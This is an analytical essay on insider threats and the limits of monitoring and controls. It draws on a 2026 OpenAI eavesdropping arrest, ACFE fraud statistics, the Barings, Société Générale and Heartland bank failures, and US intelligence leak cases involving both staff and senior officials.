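According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on September 30, 2026. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it around September 28. Meetings in the room often covered confidential research, product plans and dealings with the government. Camera footage showed an engineer, who had worked for the company since July 2025, near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

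The conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI installed one after the recorder was found, and it filmed the engineer checking behind the television where the recorder had been. The company said it had also used its own AI models to work out where the device came from. It reported the matter to the FBI and fired the engineer.

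The cameras therefore helped to identify a suspect within days, but they did not prevent the installation or reveal it. Staff found the recorder first, after it had probably been in place for about two days. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reports that investigators did not know whether the recorder had captured a conversation, because OpenAI could not recover or decrypt the files. If it had captured one that nobody had yet listened to, the staff who found the recorder prevented the loss.

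About six weeks before the installation, according to Gioino, the engineer had also asked an internal AI tool about meeting rooms and where outside partners usually met. An employee might ask such questions for ordinary reasons. The questions became useful evidence once there was a suspect, but it is not publicly known whether they raised any alarm at the time.

Prosecutors have since alleged that the engineer also uploaded files to an outside storage service and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). OpenAI had said in October that it had no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors also allege he was preparing to leave the United States. If he was, a slower investigation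 might have identified him only after he had left.

The accused was not a senior insider and had no say in whether the company called the FBI. The footage was suspicious partly because he had no reason to be near the room. An executive who regularly held meetings there could appear on camera every day without attracting attention.

### From small thefts to a single large one

For ordinary staff, the case for detective controls is strong. The restaurant software changed behaviour with few dismissals, and OpenAI's cameras helped produce a suspect quickly. The field studies measure many acts, most of them fairly small, and a control that prevents a quarter of such acts is well worth having. But the same success rate protects a secret much less. If four employees each intended to copy a model's weights and monitoring deterred one, the company would still lose the weights.

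The Indonesian and Brazilian results also show that monitoring can restrain leaders when the auditors answer to someone else. Neither study tested monitoring of a leader who could dismiss the auditors or rewrite their report. The closest evidence is from Olken's comment forms, which reduced missing money only when they bypassed the officials whose work they covered.

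## Bank fraud by traders and chief executives

Fraud investigators sometimes deal with suspects who could fire the people checking on them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, surveys its members every two years about people who defraud their own employers. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000 and total losses of more than $3.4 billion.

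### Losses and detection by rank

| Main perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to detection | Dismissed | No internal punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% | 2% |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% | 2% |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% | 12% |

A typical fraud by an owner or executive costs more than nine times as much as one by an ordinary employee. It goes undetected nearly three times as long and costs about three times as much per month, $20,700 compared with $6,300. The gap is wider in banking and financial services, where the median loss is $1.4 million for owners and executives and $64,000 for employees.

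The last two columns fit the argument that rank makes a decision to act on logged evidence less likely. However, some of these people owned the business, and a company can't easily dismiss its owner. Others may have resigned or left before the investigation ended.

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, and most of the rest from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources. Automated transaction monitoring found no more than 5% of the frauds, but it found them sooner, after a median of 7 months compared with 12 for tips, which is a reason to have software read the logs.

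ACFE also asked investigators what weakness had contributed most to each fraud. They blamed a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases, override of existing controls in 19% and a lack of management review in 18%. Override accounted for about a fifth of cases at every rank. Ordinary employees have little rank to use, so ACFE's category is probably broader than the use of rank. For owners and executives, investigators blamed "poor tone at the top" in 20% of cases, which may often describe the same behaviour. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate of how often senior insiders use their authority to get around a control.

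### Why the figures may mislead

ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the investigator had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The survey therefore excludes frauds that nobody detected and those that a senior insider kept from being investigated. If executives are better at hiding fraud or stopping inquiries, the table understates the difference that rank makes. But if companies overlook an executive's small abuses and investigate only the large ones, the table's median loss for executives is too high.

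Executives also control larger sums, so a chief executive who steals 1% of the money within reach will take far more than a cashier who does the same, even if the controls work equally well against both. It is harder to explain by the sums alone why executives' fraud takes longer to detect, though they may commit kinds of fraud that take longer to find. False financial statements, which go undetected for a median of 24 months, featured in 20% of cases in executive and upper management departments, compared with 6% of cases overall.

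Similar caution applies to ACFE's evidence that controls work. Organisations that actively monitored their data had a median loss of $70,000, compared with $150,000 for those that did not. Frauds lasted a median of 8 months in organisations with surprise audits and 16 months in those without. These differences are large enough to take seriously, but organisations with such controls tend to be bigger and may differ in other ways.

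The survey doesn't trace what happened to each warning before a fraud came to light. Official and internal inquiries into three bank frauds do.

### Barings: a warning six months before the collapse

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of losses at its futures subsidiary in Singapore. The British government published the official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), that July. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarizes its findings.

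Nick Leeson, who ran the subsidiary, had permission to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Barings considered this low-risk because it did not involve betting on whether prices would rise or fall. For about two and a half years, Leeson made such bets anyway, mainly on Japanese shares and government bonds. As general manager he also controlled the back office, which recorded and settled trades, and he used that position to hide his losses from London.

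Segregation of duties should prevent a trader from also managing the people who record his trades. Leeson held both roles in Singapore, and his authority over the people keeping the records made him a senior insider there. His managers in London could have removed him from either role, but he reported through several lines of management, and it appeared afterwards that nobody had taken ultimate responsibility for monitoring him.

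London had a clear warning in August 1994, when an internal audit identified many of the weaknesses in the Singapore office. The Independent, citing confidential documents from after the collapse, reported that the auditors wanted Leeson to stop supervising the accounts immediately. Senior managers met repeatedly from October onwards but took no action.

Barings received another warning on 11 January 1995, when the Singapore exchange complained that Leeson's absence was the bank's only reason for not explaining a $100 million shortfall in one account. The Independent also reported that on 13 February, 13 days before Barings collapsed, the bank's head of group risk control dismissed a $75 million discrepancy as an "operational error".

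Even without these warnings, the Singapore office's results should have raised questions. At one point its supposedly low-risk trading produced more than 60% of the revenue from Barings' worldwide derivatives business. Shortly before the collapse, the group had sent the subsidiary funds equal to twice the group's own capital.

At the end of 1994, Barings' hidden losses were just over £200 million, compared with recorded capital of about £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia suggests that Barings might have survived if it had discovered the losses then, although The Independent reported evidence that it was already technically bankrupt. By 27 February the losses had reached £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. A quarter of the gross losses arose on a single day. Managers had about six months to act on the audit, but would have had almost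 no time to act if they waited for the final losses to appear.

The inquiry blamed the collapse mainly on people failing to do their jobs properly, rather than on the complexity of the trades. Its lessons for managers included clearly separating duties and promptly fixing any serious weakness that auditors find.

### Société Générale: 74 alerts

At the French bank Société Générale, divisions separate from the traders recorded trades, checked the accounts and measured risk. Even so, in January 2008 the trader Jérôme Kerviel built up unauthorised bets worth €49 billion. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, explains how he did it.

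The inspectors defined an alert as any email exchange in which control staff had raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They found 74 alerts, of which 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked and 10 had no established link. The bank therefore had fewer than 74 chances to expose him, but 39 directly linked alerts is still a large number.

Most of the alerts ended when Kerviel gave control staff a false explanation or changed the entry they had asked about, which seemed to resolve the anomaly. He used forged emails seven times. The inspectors found that staff had rarely broken the bank's procedures. But those procedures often did not require them to verify a trader's answer or inform a superior, even when the sums were very large. The anomalies also reached different teams, which made the pattern harder to see.

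In April and May 2007, staff told the managers two and three levels above Kerviel about accounting anomalies that his explanations did not resolve, but neither reacted. In November, the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank twice to ask about his trading, including the purchase of 6,000 futures contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. The bank passed on Kerviel's explanations, and his direct manager did not pursue the matter.

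Kerviel had been poorly supervised for some time. His previous manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank did not replace him until April. During the gap, Kerviel himself approved the March earnings of his main trading account. Later that year, he declared earnings of €25 million from trading with the bank's own money, although the inspectors calculated that the strategy he claimed to be using had produced only about €3 million.

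A check on the bank's capital requirements exposed the fraud on 18 January 2008. The bank spent three days closing the positions and lost €6.4 billion. Kerviel had hidden a profit of about €1.5 billion from 2007, so the net loss was €4.9 billion. He had started building the final position only on 2 January, so if someone had followed up the Eurex letters before the end of 2007, the bank would probably have faced a scandal but no net loss.

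*Mission Green* criticises Kerviel's managers at length, although a bank that investigates itself has an interest in presenting its staff as the victims of a clever deceiver. It also stresses how effective his lies were. Christian Noyer, then governor of the Bank of France, similarly told a French Senate committee that the controls which had worked "were not subject to the appropriate follow-up", according to Accountancy Age's *Bank of France governor slams SocGen's controls*.

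Kerviel had at least five levels of management above him and no power over the careers of the staff who questioned him. They still accepted his explanations, and would have had even more reason to accept them from a chief executive.

### Heartland: approval by subordinates

Heartland Tri-State Bank had four branches and about $139 million in assets. It was based in Elkhart, Kansas, a town of about 2,000 people. Its chief executive, Shan Hanes, had worked for the bank and its predecessor for some 30 years and was one of the larger shareholders in its parent company. The bank failed in July 2023, and the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG) investigated why and published its findings in *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024).

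Between May 30 and July 7, 2023, Hanes had staff send ten wire transfers, totalling $47.1 million of the bank's money, to a cryptocurrency account in his own name. (The number is 11 in the Justice Department statement that Federal Reserve OIG (2024) published after his sentencing.) He had apparently fallen for a scam in which fraudsters win a victim's trust and then persuade the victim to put more and more money into investments that do not exist. The money then went to accounts that the scammers seem to have controlled.

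The transfers were far outside the bank's normal business. In April 2022, the month examiners had sampled, only one of its 16 outgoing wires exceeded $1 million. Hanes's wires ranged from $1.4 million to $10.3 million and totaled more than three times the bank's capital of $13.7 million. To pay for them, Heartland borrowed about $24 million from another bank and $21 million from a federal home loan bank, which it had not used in the previous three years.

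Heartland had preventive controls that should have limited the damage. Its wire system had a built-in daily limit of $5 million per sender, yet three of the first seven transfers exceeded it. On June 24 the board approved a policy that lowered the limit to $3 million and required an officer to approve every wire. The remaining three transfers all exceeded the new limit, one of them by $5 million.

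The bank also used a form of multi-party authorization, requiring more than one employee to complete a transfer, and Federal Reserve OIG found that staff had followed this rule. But the approvers were Hanes's subordinates. They included the chief financial officer, who was also the compliance officer responsible for reporting suspicious transactions to the authorities, and who approved transfers that should have been reported.

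Fear of the chief executive may explain why nobody refused. In 2017 and 2022, examiners had described Hanes as a dominant official, and the Federal Reserve OIG believes his position made staff reluctant to question him. Its evidence for this comes largely from interviews with Federal Reserve staff, who said bank employees "may have been hesitant". The OIG also believes employees did not know enough about cryptocurrency scams. Some may have trusted Hanes rather than feared him. Experiments on obedience and joint approval test these explanations more directly than one bank's failure can.

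Even perfect enforcement of the daily limit might not have saved Heartland. A single sender could have transferred $15 million, more than the bank's capital, in three days without breaking the $5 million limit. Like an egress limit, a daily cap only gives somebody time to intervene.

Reporting rules would not have guaranteed a quick response either. A US bank generally has 30 days to report a suspicious transaction after first detecting grounds for suspicion. If Heartland's staff had become suspicious on the day of the first wire and used all 30 days, seven of the ten transfers would have gone through before the bank reported anything. The bank actually filed its first report on July 24, more than two weeks after the last transfer.

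A customer helped bring the matter to the board. According to Bank Director, Hanes asked one of the bank's biggest farm clients for a $12 million loan after most of the damage was done. Frank on Fraud's *It Was Internal Fraud. Bank CEO Sinks His Bank* reports that the client later took his concerns to a director. On July 21 the chief financial officer told the Federal Reserve about the transfers. Regulators can remove a banker from office, but they learned of Hanes's conduct two weeks after the last wire. The state closed the bank on July 28.

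An analyst later found that the authorities might be able to freeze and recover $8 million to $12 million. By comparison, 56% of the organisations in ACFE's survey recovered nothing. Heartland's shareholders lost their entire investment, and the failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $54 million.

Hanes pleaded guilty to embezzlement and was sentenced to 24 years and five months in prison. The prospect of such a penalty had not deterred him, perhaps because he believed the investments were real and expected to repay the money before anyone noticed.

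### Warnings without consequences and rules without independence

At both Barings and Société Générale, people with the authority to stop the trader had enough information to justify a closer look. London managers could have taken the accounts away from Leeson in August 1994, and Kerviel's superiors could have ordered a proper review after the Eurex letters. Better records would have helped somewhat, especially at Société Générale, where the inspectors identified several missing checks, but both banks failed to pursue warnings they already had. The banks needed a rule that sent any unexplained anomaly to someone outside the trader's control, who could suspend the trading until they had verified the answer.

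At Heartland, an extra alert to the chief financial officer would have achieved little because the officer already knew about the transfers. The bank had a spending limit and a two-person rule, but everyone who operated these controls worked for Hanes, the person the controls were supposed to restrain. Adding a third or fourth approver from the same staff might have made an objection more likely, but it would not have protected the objector from Hanes.

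The Federal Reserve OIG suggests that transfers above a certain size should have required the board's approval. Six of Heartland's nine directors came from outside the bank, so Hanes would have had to explain a $10 million cryptocurrency transfer to people who did not work for him before the money left. A friendly board might still have agreed, particularly in a small town where the chief executive was prominent.

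Detection also failed at Heartland, where nobody reported the transfers in time. OIG believes an earlier report could have reduced the losses. The case shows that a preventive control can fail completely when a senior insider directs the people who operate it, even if they follow part of the written procedure exactly. It does not prove that preventive controls are better than detective ones.

Examiners had missed this weakness. In every examination from 2017 to 2022, they judged Heartland's internal controls adequate and praised its separation of duties and dual controls. Those judgements may have been reasonable for ordinary staff, whose colleagues would have had good reason to refuse a $10 million transfer to a personal account.

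### Why auditors assume that managers can override controls

International Standard on Auditing 240, which sets out auditors' duties concerning fraud, requires auditors to treat management override of controls as a significant risk in every organisation, however good its controls are. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board kept this rule in its 2025 revision of the standard, which applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026.

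Auditors have to check whether managers have overridden controls, even if they have tested those controls and found the managers honest in previous years. This is because managers can alter accounting records, or tell others to alter them, while the controls appear to work normally. The risk exists in every organisation, though it is higher in some than in others, and auditors cannot predict what form an override will take.

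The standard therefore requires three kinds of work regardless of how the auditor rates the risk. Auditors must test journal entries (the individual changes to a company's books) and other adjustments made while preparing the accounts. They must examine accounting estimates, such as a bank's expected losses on its loans, for signs that managers have biased them. For significant transactions outside the normal course of business, they must consider whether the stated business reason makes sense or whether the transaction may have been meant to hide fraud.

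Auditors must also make some of their tests unpredictable, since a manager who knows the usual routine can prepare for it. If they suspect management is involved in fraud, they have to tell the people who oversee management, normally the board, and consider whether they must inform an outside authority. This lets them report their suspicions without going through the chief executive, an option that Heartland's approval process lacked.

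These tests might well have exposed the fraud at Heartland eventually. Federal Reserve examiners found $36.2 million in a suspense account, which temporarily holds items a bank has not yet classified, and one person involved in the examination said it had obscured the losses. An auditor testing unusual entries would have had good reason to ask about a sum that large. But Hanes sent all the wires within six weeks, so an annual audit could easily have come too late.

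Barings had a similar problem with timing, as it collapsed before its auditors had finished their work on the 1994 accounts. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that the inquiry doubted the bank's London auditors had tested its controls effectively (Hansard, 1995). More thorough tests would probably have shown that Barings lacked support for the Singapore office's requests for money.

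ACFE's figures also suggest that external audits work slowly, since frauds that external auditors detected first had lasted a median of 18 months, compared with 12 months for all frauds. The audits may still deter some managers or limit what they can hide. But the standard concerns false or misleading accounts, and many abuses of authority leave the accounts unchanged. An executive who orders a copy of a secret file makes no journal entry, so an auditor could complete every required test without finding any sign of the copying.

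## Leaks of classified information by staff and senior officials

Copying a secret file leaves no trace in financial accounts, but it may leave one in a computer log. US agencies that hold classified information have kept such logs for decades, and official inquiries describe in detail what happened when someone took secrets anyway. The process leading from a log record to a penalty failed at different stages in the best-known staff cases, but in cases involving senior officials it tended to fail at the last stage, when someone had to decide whether to act.

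### A theft without a record

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools, known as Vault 7. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee had taken the data in spring 2016. The CIA did not monitor users' activity on the network that held the tools or thoroughly audit the network's servers, so it learned of the theft from WikiLeaks about a year later. The task force wrote that the CIA might still not have known if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet.

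The task force had so little evidence that it could say only that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, which is almost 190 times as much. Users also shared administrators' passwords, so even a good log might not have shown which of them copied the files.

The system met all the agency's requirements at the time. The CIA had protected its main office network well but let the units that ran specialised systems decide how, or whether, to police themselves. The unit in question had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems.

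The folder that held the finished versions of the tools was better protected, and the task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. This is some evidence that restricting access worked, although the folder's size also made it harder to copy.

Investigators eventually identified Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, as the culprit, and a jury convicted him of the theft in 2022. The public knows about the missing controls largely because prosecutors used part of the task force's report as evidence. Senator Ron Wyden published the redacted excerpt in 2020. He had obtained it from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

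### Records that nobody read in time

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Soviet and later Russian intelligence on and off from 1979 to 2001. He helped expose at least three people whom the Soviet authorities then executed. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) calls him the most damaging spy in the bureau's history, but not a master spy.

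In his last years as a spy, Hanssen made thousands of searches in the FBI's case system for information he had no need to see. He also searched for his own name and address to check whether anyone suspected him. The system could produce an audit trail, as Justice Department rules required, but the FBI checked it only after someone made an allegation. The inspector general concluded that an audit would have given the FBI reason to investigate Hanssen, since he could hardly have explained searching for his own name.

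The FBI's search for the spy focused on an innocent CIA officer. In 1999 Hanssen found that investigation in the case system and read about it, as any suspect with broad access might. The bureau identified him only in late 2000, with the help of new information. A judge sentenced him to life in prison.

After his arrest, Hanssen said he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. A convicted spy has reasons to blame lax security, but the remark fits the field studies of monitoring, in which people responded to the consequences they expected. He thought a serious check of his finances, rather than an audit of his computer use, would have deterred him most. He had deposited thousands of dollars of Soviet cash in his own name at a bank one block from FBI headquarters.

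Colleagues also missed or excused warning signs. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, another FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's house, and the supervisor dismissed the concern. Hanssen later broke into colleagues' computers, grew nervous and reported it himself, claiming he had done it to demonstrate poor security, and nobody questioned the story. His personnel and security files recorded none of his security breaches.

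By 2003 the FBI had begun to use the audit function, but it relied on the agents in charge of each case to review access to their own files, and they did so only after the access had occurred. Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) reported that a follow-up four years later found improvements that were still incomplete.

Edward Snowden was a contractor who administered computer systems in Hawaii for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he began removing documents in the summer of 2012 and took about 1.5 million in all. The NSA logged what users did on its network, but Snowden's job included moving large numbers of files, so the volume he copied raised no alert. A fellow administrator noticed how much storage he was using and asked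 about it. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties, and the matter seems to have gone no further.

In May 2013 Snowden told his employer he needed medical leave and flew to Hong Kong. The company started looking for him on 3 June, the first working day after his leave ended. It reported him to the NSA two days later, the day a newspaper published the first of his disclosures. The NSA then used forensic evidence to reconstruct what he had done. The reconstruction helped the government estimate the damage but could not retrieve any documents, and Snowden was soon in Russia, out of reach of the criminal charges against him.

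The committee voted unanimously to adopt the review, but its account of Snowden's character and motives is disputed. The Century Foundation, a think tank, published a commentary calling the review's public summary one-sided and contemptuous of fact. The committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his colleagues, partly to avoid disrupting a future trial. Snowden says he acted to inform the public about unlawful surveillance and that he first raised his concerns with officials, though the committee found no evidence that he had raised them. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that one programme he revealed, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, had been illegal. None of this affects the finding most relevant to controls, that the NSA did not notice the copying for almost a year.

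### Supervisors who noticed and kept quiet

Jack Teixeira, a junior computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified information to a chat group on Discord, including documents about a current war. The FBI assessed that he had started as early as February 2022. It arrested him in April 2023.

The people around him had noticed that something was wrong. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four incidents:

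- In July or August 2022 someone saw Teixeira reading intelligence reports that he did not need for his work. A supervisor heard about it but wrote nothing down.
- In September a colleague saw him copying information onto a note. His superiors told him to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he did.
- In October he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that those present suspected he was drawing on secret material. His superiors ordered him to stop his research.
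- In January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence reports again.

After the fourth incident, the unit told security officials, but gave them a much milder account and none of the written records. Three people who understood their duty to report deliberately withheld some details. Members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". The inspector general concluded that a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months.

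The supervisors knew of Teixeira's curiosity and disobedience but were unaware, according to CBS News, that he was posting the material. The Air National Guard still disciplined 15 people, ranging in rank from staff sergeant to colonel, Task & Purpose reported.

### What the NSA changed after Snowden

In June 2013 the NSA began Secure the Net, a programme of 40 security improvements intended to tighten controls on its computers and data and to watch its staff more closely. Several were preventive. The House committee believed that relatively simple measures, such as requiring two people to transfer data to removable storage, would have stopped Snowden or dramatically reduced what he could take.

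The NSA's director wanted all 40 Secure-the-Net initiatives finished by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. Congress asked for an independent check, which the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report has since been declassified with many passages redacted.

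The auditors chose seven improvements they considered especially important and visited four sites. They found that the NSA had properly carried out two of the seven. It had sorted its administrators into tiers with different levels of access, and had counted them and removed privileges from those who did not need them.

Two more were partly complete. One required two people to be present for access to data centres and machine rooms, but at three of the four sites the auditors found unlocked equipment racks inside those rooms. The other required administrators to prove their identity in two stages, but the NSA had not extended it to everyone whose access posed a high risk.

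The NSA had not effectively carried out the remaining three. It lacked technology to oversee everything that privileged users did, and it had not reduced the number of those users or the number of people authorised to transfer data. It could not show how many there had been at the start, because it no longer had the spreadsheet on which it had counted privileged users, and its list of people who could transfer data had become corrupted in the months before the breach. The NSA made people reapply for their privileges and reported the result as a reduction, but the numbers then rose steadily. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) credits the agency with cutting the number of administrators. Some did lose privileges they did not need, but the total number of privileged users did not fall.

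The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General tested a two-person rule that controls entry to machine rooms. The House committee directed the NSA to apply a separate "two person rule" to its most privileged administrators and some in the tier below. The audit of the machine rooms does not show whether an administrator at a keyboard needed a colleague's approval.

The NSA accepted all the recommendations, though the auditors thought some of its plans were too vague. The agency argued that it had acted urgently after a serious breach and that no measure could completely remove the insider threat. The auditors agreed with both points but held that it should have had a strategy and a way to measure progress. According to the House committee, four of the 40 improvements were still outstanding as of August 2016.

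An agency that reports on its own controls has an incentive to call them finished, and in this case it took outside auditors to find the gaps. The seven improvements also apply mainly to people whose jobs are to administer computers and transfer data. An agency head seldom has an administrator's account and doesn't need one to mishandle secrets.

### John Deutch and the officials who handled his case

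John Deutch led the CIA as Director of Central Intelligence from May 1995 to December 1996. Three days after his last day, people working for the agency found classified material on a government computer at his home in Maryland. The computer was meant only for unclassified work and had been connected to the internet. The CIA Inspector General's *Improper Handling of Classified Information by John M. Deutch* (2000) showed that he had used such computers for classified work throughout his time as director, at two homes and in his offices. The files dealt with covert action, intercepted communications and the budget for spy satellites. Deutch knew the rules and had been briefed on computer attacks.

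Deutch admitted that he was wrong to use an unsecured computer, but stressed that investigators had found no sign that anyone else obtained the information (CBS News). The CIA (1999) also said that its inspector general had found no evidence of a loss, although the potential for damage existed. According to Inside Defense, Deutch told the inspector general that he had deliberately used unclassified computers to keep other CIA officials from reaching his files through the agency's network. A director may have good reasons for privacy, but this also hid his work from the people responsible for protecting it.

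Staff had been uneasy even before the discovery. Deutch wanted to keep his government computers after he left, and a senior agency lawyer advised that this would be legal only if he became a consultant and used them solely for government business. She had reservations, but the general counsel, Michael O'Neil, told her to help draw up an unpaid consulting contract. A colleague wrote a memo about the advice, which they both signed, and he sealed the only copy in an envelope because he expected the CIA Inspector General to investigate one day. He told investigators that he had never done this before in his career and had judged it "unwise" to tell O'Neil. He kept the record privately because he did not trust the normal channel, and it became useful only when someone independent asked.

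After the discovery, people who had worked for Deutch decided how to handle it. O'Neil told him about it the same day, and for several weeks kept four of the storage cards that investigators needed. The general counsel's office decided not to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. Senior officials did not allow a formal interview. A January 1997 memo from the acting director, by then Deutch's former deputy George Tenet, said that Deutch should keep his security clearances for the rest of the year. In November, Tenet approved temporary access to CIA information for Deutch and other members of a government commission, without a lie detector test.

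The agency's security staff had reviewed 17,000 pages of recovered material by March 1997. They gave senior managers the results that summer, but the managers did not properly resolve the matter. In August, technicians confirmed that some of the original storage media had been destroyed, which an agency lawyer had supported to protect Deutch's privacy.

The inspector general's office was also slow, even though it was independent of the director's staff. It heard of the discovery within two weeks but opened a formal investigation only in early 1998, after learning more during an unrelated inquiry. It referred the case to the Justice Department that March, 15 months after the discovery. Without that referral, the case might well have ended inside the agency.

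Attorney General Janet Reno declined to prosecute in April 1999 and suggested a review of Deutch's clearances, which Tenet suspended in August. Other inquiries followed, including one into Deutch's earlier conduct at the Defense Department, described in Secrecy News' *Pentagon IG Report Finds Deutch Behavior "Egregious"* (2000). The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Former Director of Central Intelligence John M. Deutch* (2000) quotes the committee's Republican chairman, Richard Shelby, who found Deutch's explanations "not wholly satisfactory". The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that by May 2000 a prosecutor re-examining the case seemed to favour a misdemeanour charge. Deutch agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour in January 2001, but Clinton pardoned him the next day, before prosecutors had filed the case.

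The CIA reprimanded or admonished six people over its handling of the matter, according to a news report reposted by Information Security News. The agency acknowledged not following its normal procedures. Its inspector general concluded that the agency could have been more aggressive but that nobody had intentionally impeded the investigation. Deference to a former chief can therefore delay an investigation about as much as a cover-up would.

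### Berger, Petraeus and Hegseth

In 2003 Sandy Berger, who had been President Clinton's national security adviser, visited the National Archives to review documents for the commission investigating the September 11 attacks. He secretly removed five copies of a classified document about the government's response to terrorist threats and later cut up three of them, according to a Washington Post report quoted by the Cato Institute. On one visit he hid papers under a nearby construction trailer to collect later.

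Archives employees saw Berger bend down and fiddle with something white around his ankles. CBS News, citing the findings of the Archives' inspector general, Paul Brachfeld, reported that they did not feel they had enough information to confront someone of his stature. When officials did ask about missing documents, Berger denied taking them. The inspector general's office referred the case to the Justice Department. According to the office's statement, quoted in beSpacific's *NARA OIG Berger Report*, the department and the FBI then ran the criminal investigation.

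Former national security adviser Samuel Berger pleaded guilty to a single misdemeanour, knowingly removing classified documents (the Department of Justice's *Former National Security Advisor Samuel Berger Pleads Guilty* (2005)). A judge fined him $50,000, five times what prosecutors had recommended, and barred him from classified material for three years. His lawyer argued that the commission had received everything in the documents and that their contents still existed (JURIST's *Former Clinton advisor hid classified documents* (2006)). The Republican congressman Tom Davis replied in the Los Angeles Times (2006) that the Archives kept no inventory of some original working papers Berger had seen, so nobody could know whether he took any of them.

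David Petraeus, a retired general, directed the CIA under President Barack Obama. In 2011 he lent his biographer, with whom he had an affair, eight notebooks from his time as commander in Afghanistan. They contained highly classified information, including the identities of covert officers. The FBI came across the matter while investigating harassing emails the biographer had sent to another woman. Petraeus falsely told agents he had never given the biographer classified information.

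Petraeus pleaded guilty in 2015 to the same misdemeanour as Berger. News organisations reported that some investigators had wanted felony charges, but the Justice Department settled for the lesser charge. The judge gave him two years' probation and a $100,000 fine, up from the $40,000 in the plea agreement. In his favour, the biographer had a security clearance, though not permission to see the notebooks, and none of the classified information appeared in her book.

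In March 2025, Pete Hegseth, President Donald Trump's Secretary of Defense, used the commercial messaging app Signal to tell a group of senior officials when US aircraft would strike targets in Yemen. The messages became public because the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had mistakenly added the editor of *The Atlantic* to the group, and the magazine published them. The Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee and its senior Democrat asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate.

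The inspector general reported in December 2025 that Hegseth had sent the times of the strikes from his personal phone two to four hours in advance. The details matched an email that the military command had marked secret. Sending them this way broke the department's rules and could have endangered pilots if an enemy had seen them. The group's settings had automatically deleted some of the messages, so the inspector general relied partly on the magazine's copy. Hegseth declined an interview but wrote that he had shared only an unclassified summary and that nothing in it would endanger the troops or the mission. He said the report exonerated him. An inspector general can report misconduct by a Secretary of Defense but cannot punish it. The president, who could have dismissed Hegseth, continued to support him.

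### Did rank bring a lighter punishment?

Berger and Petraeus avoided prison, and Deutch and Hegseth were never convicted. Comparing them only with Hanssen, who sold secrets to a hostile state, or with people who published secrets in bulk would be misleading, because two lesser-known staff cases are closer. Bryan Nishimura, a naval reservist, took classified files home from Afghanistan. Nghia Pho, an NSA software developer, kept large amounts of top-secret material at his home for about five years. Prosecutors did not accuse either man of trying to pass anything on.

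| Person | Position | Conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanssen | FBI supervisor | Sold secrets to Moscow | Life in prison |
| Schulte | CIA engineer | Gave hacking tools to WikiLeaks | 40 years, partly for unrelated crimes |
| Teixeira | Junior airman | Posted secrets in a chat group | 15 years |
| Pho | NSA developer | Kept secrets at home | 5½ years |
| Nishimura | Naval reservist | Kept secrets at home | 2 years' probation, $7,500 fine |
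| Deutch | CIA director | Kept secrets on insecure computers | Lost clearances, pardoned |
| Berger | Former national security adviser | Removed and destroyed copies | Probation, $50,000 fine |
| Petraeus | General, later CIA director | Lent notebooks to biographer | 2 years' probation, $100,000 fine |
| Hegseth | Secretary of Defense | Sent strike times over Signal | No penalty |

Intent and harm explain the extremes fairly well. US law also distinguishes between kinds of mishandling. At the time of Deutch's case, according to the Los Angeles Times, gross negligence with classified information was a felony punishable by up to ten years in prison, while taking it home without permission was a misdemeanour punishable by up to one. Nishimura had no rank to protect him, and he received much the same sentence as Petraeus, with a far smaller fine.

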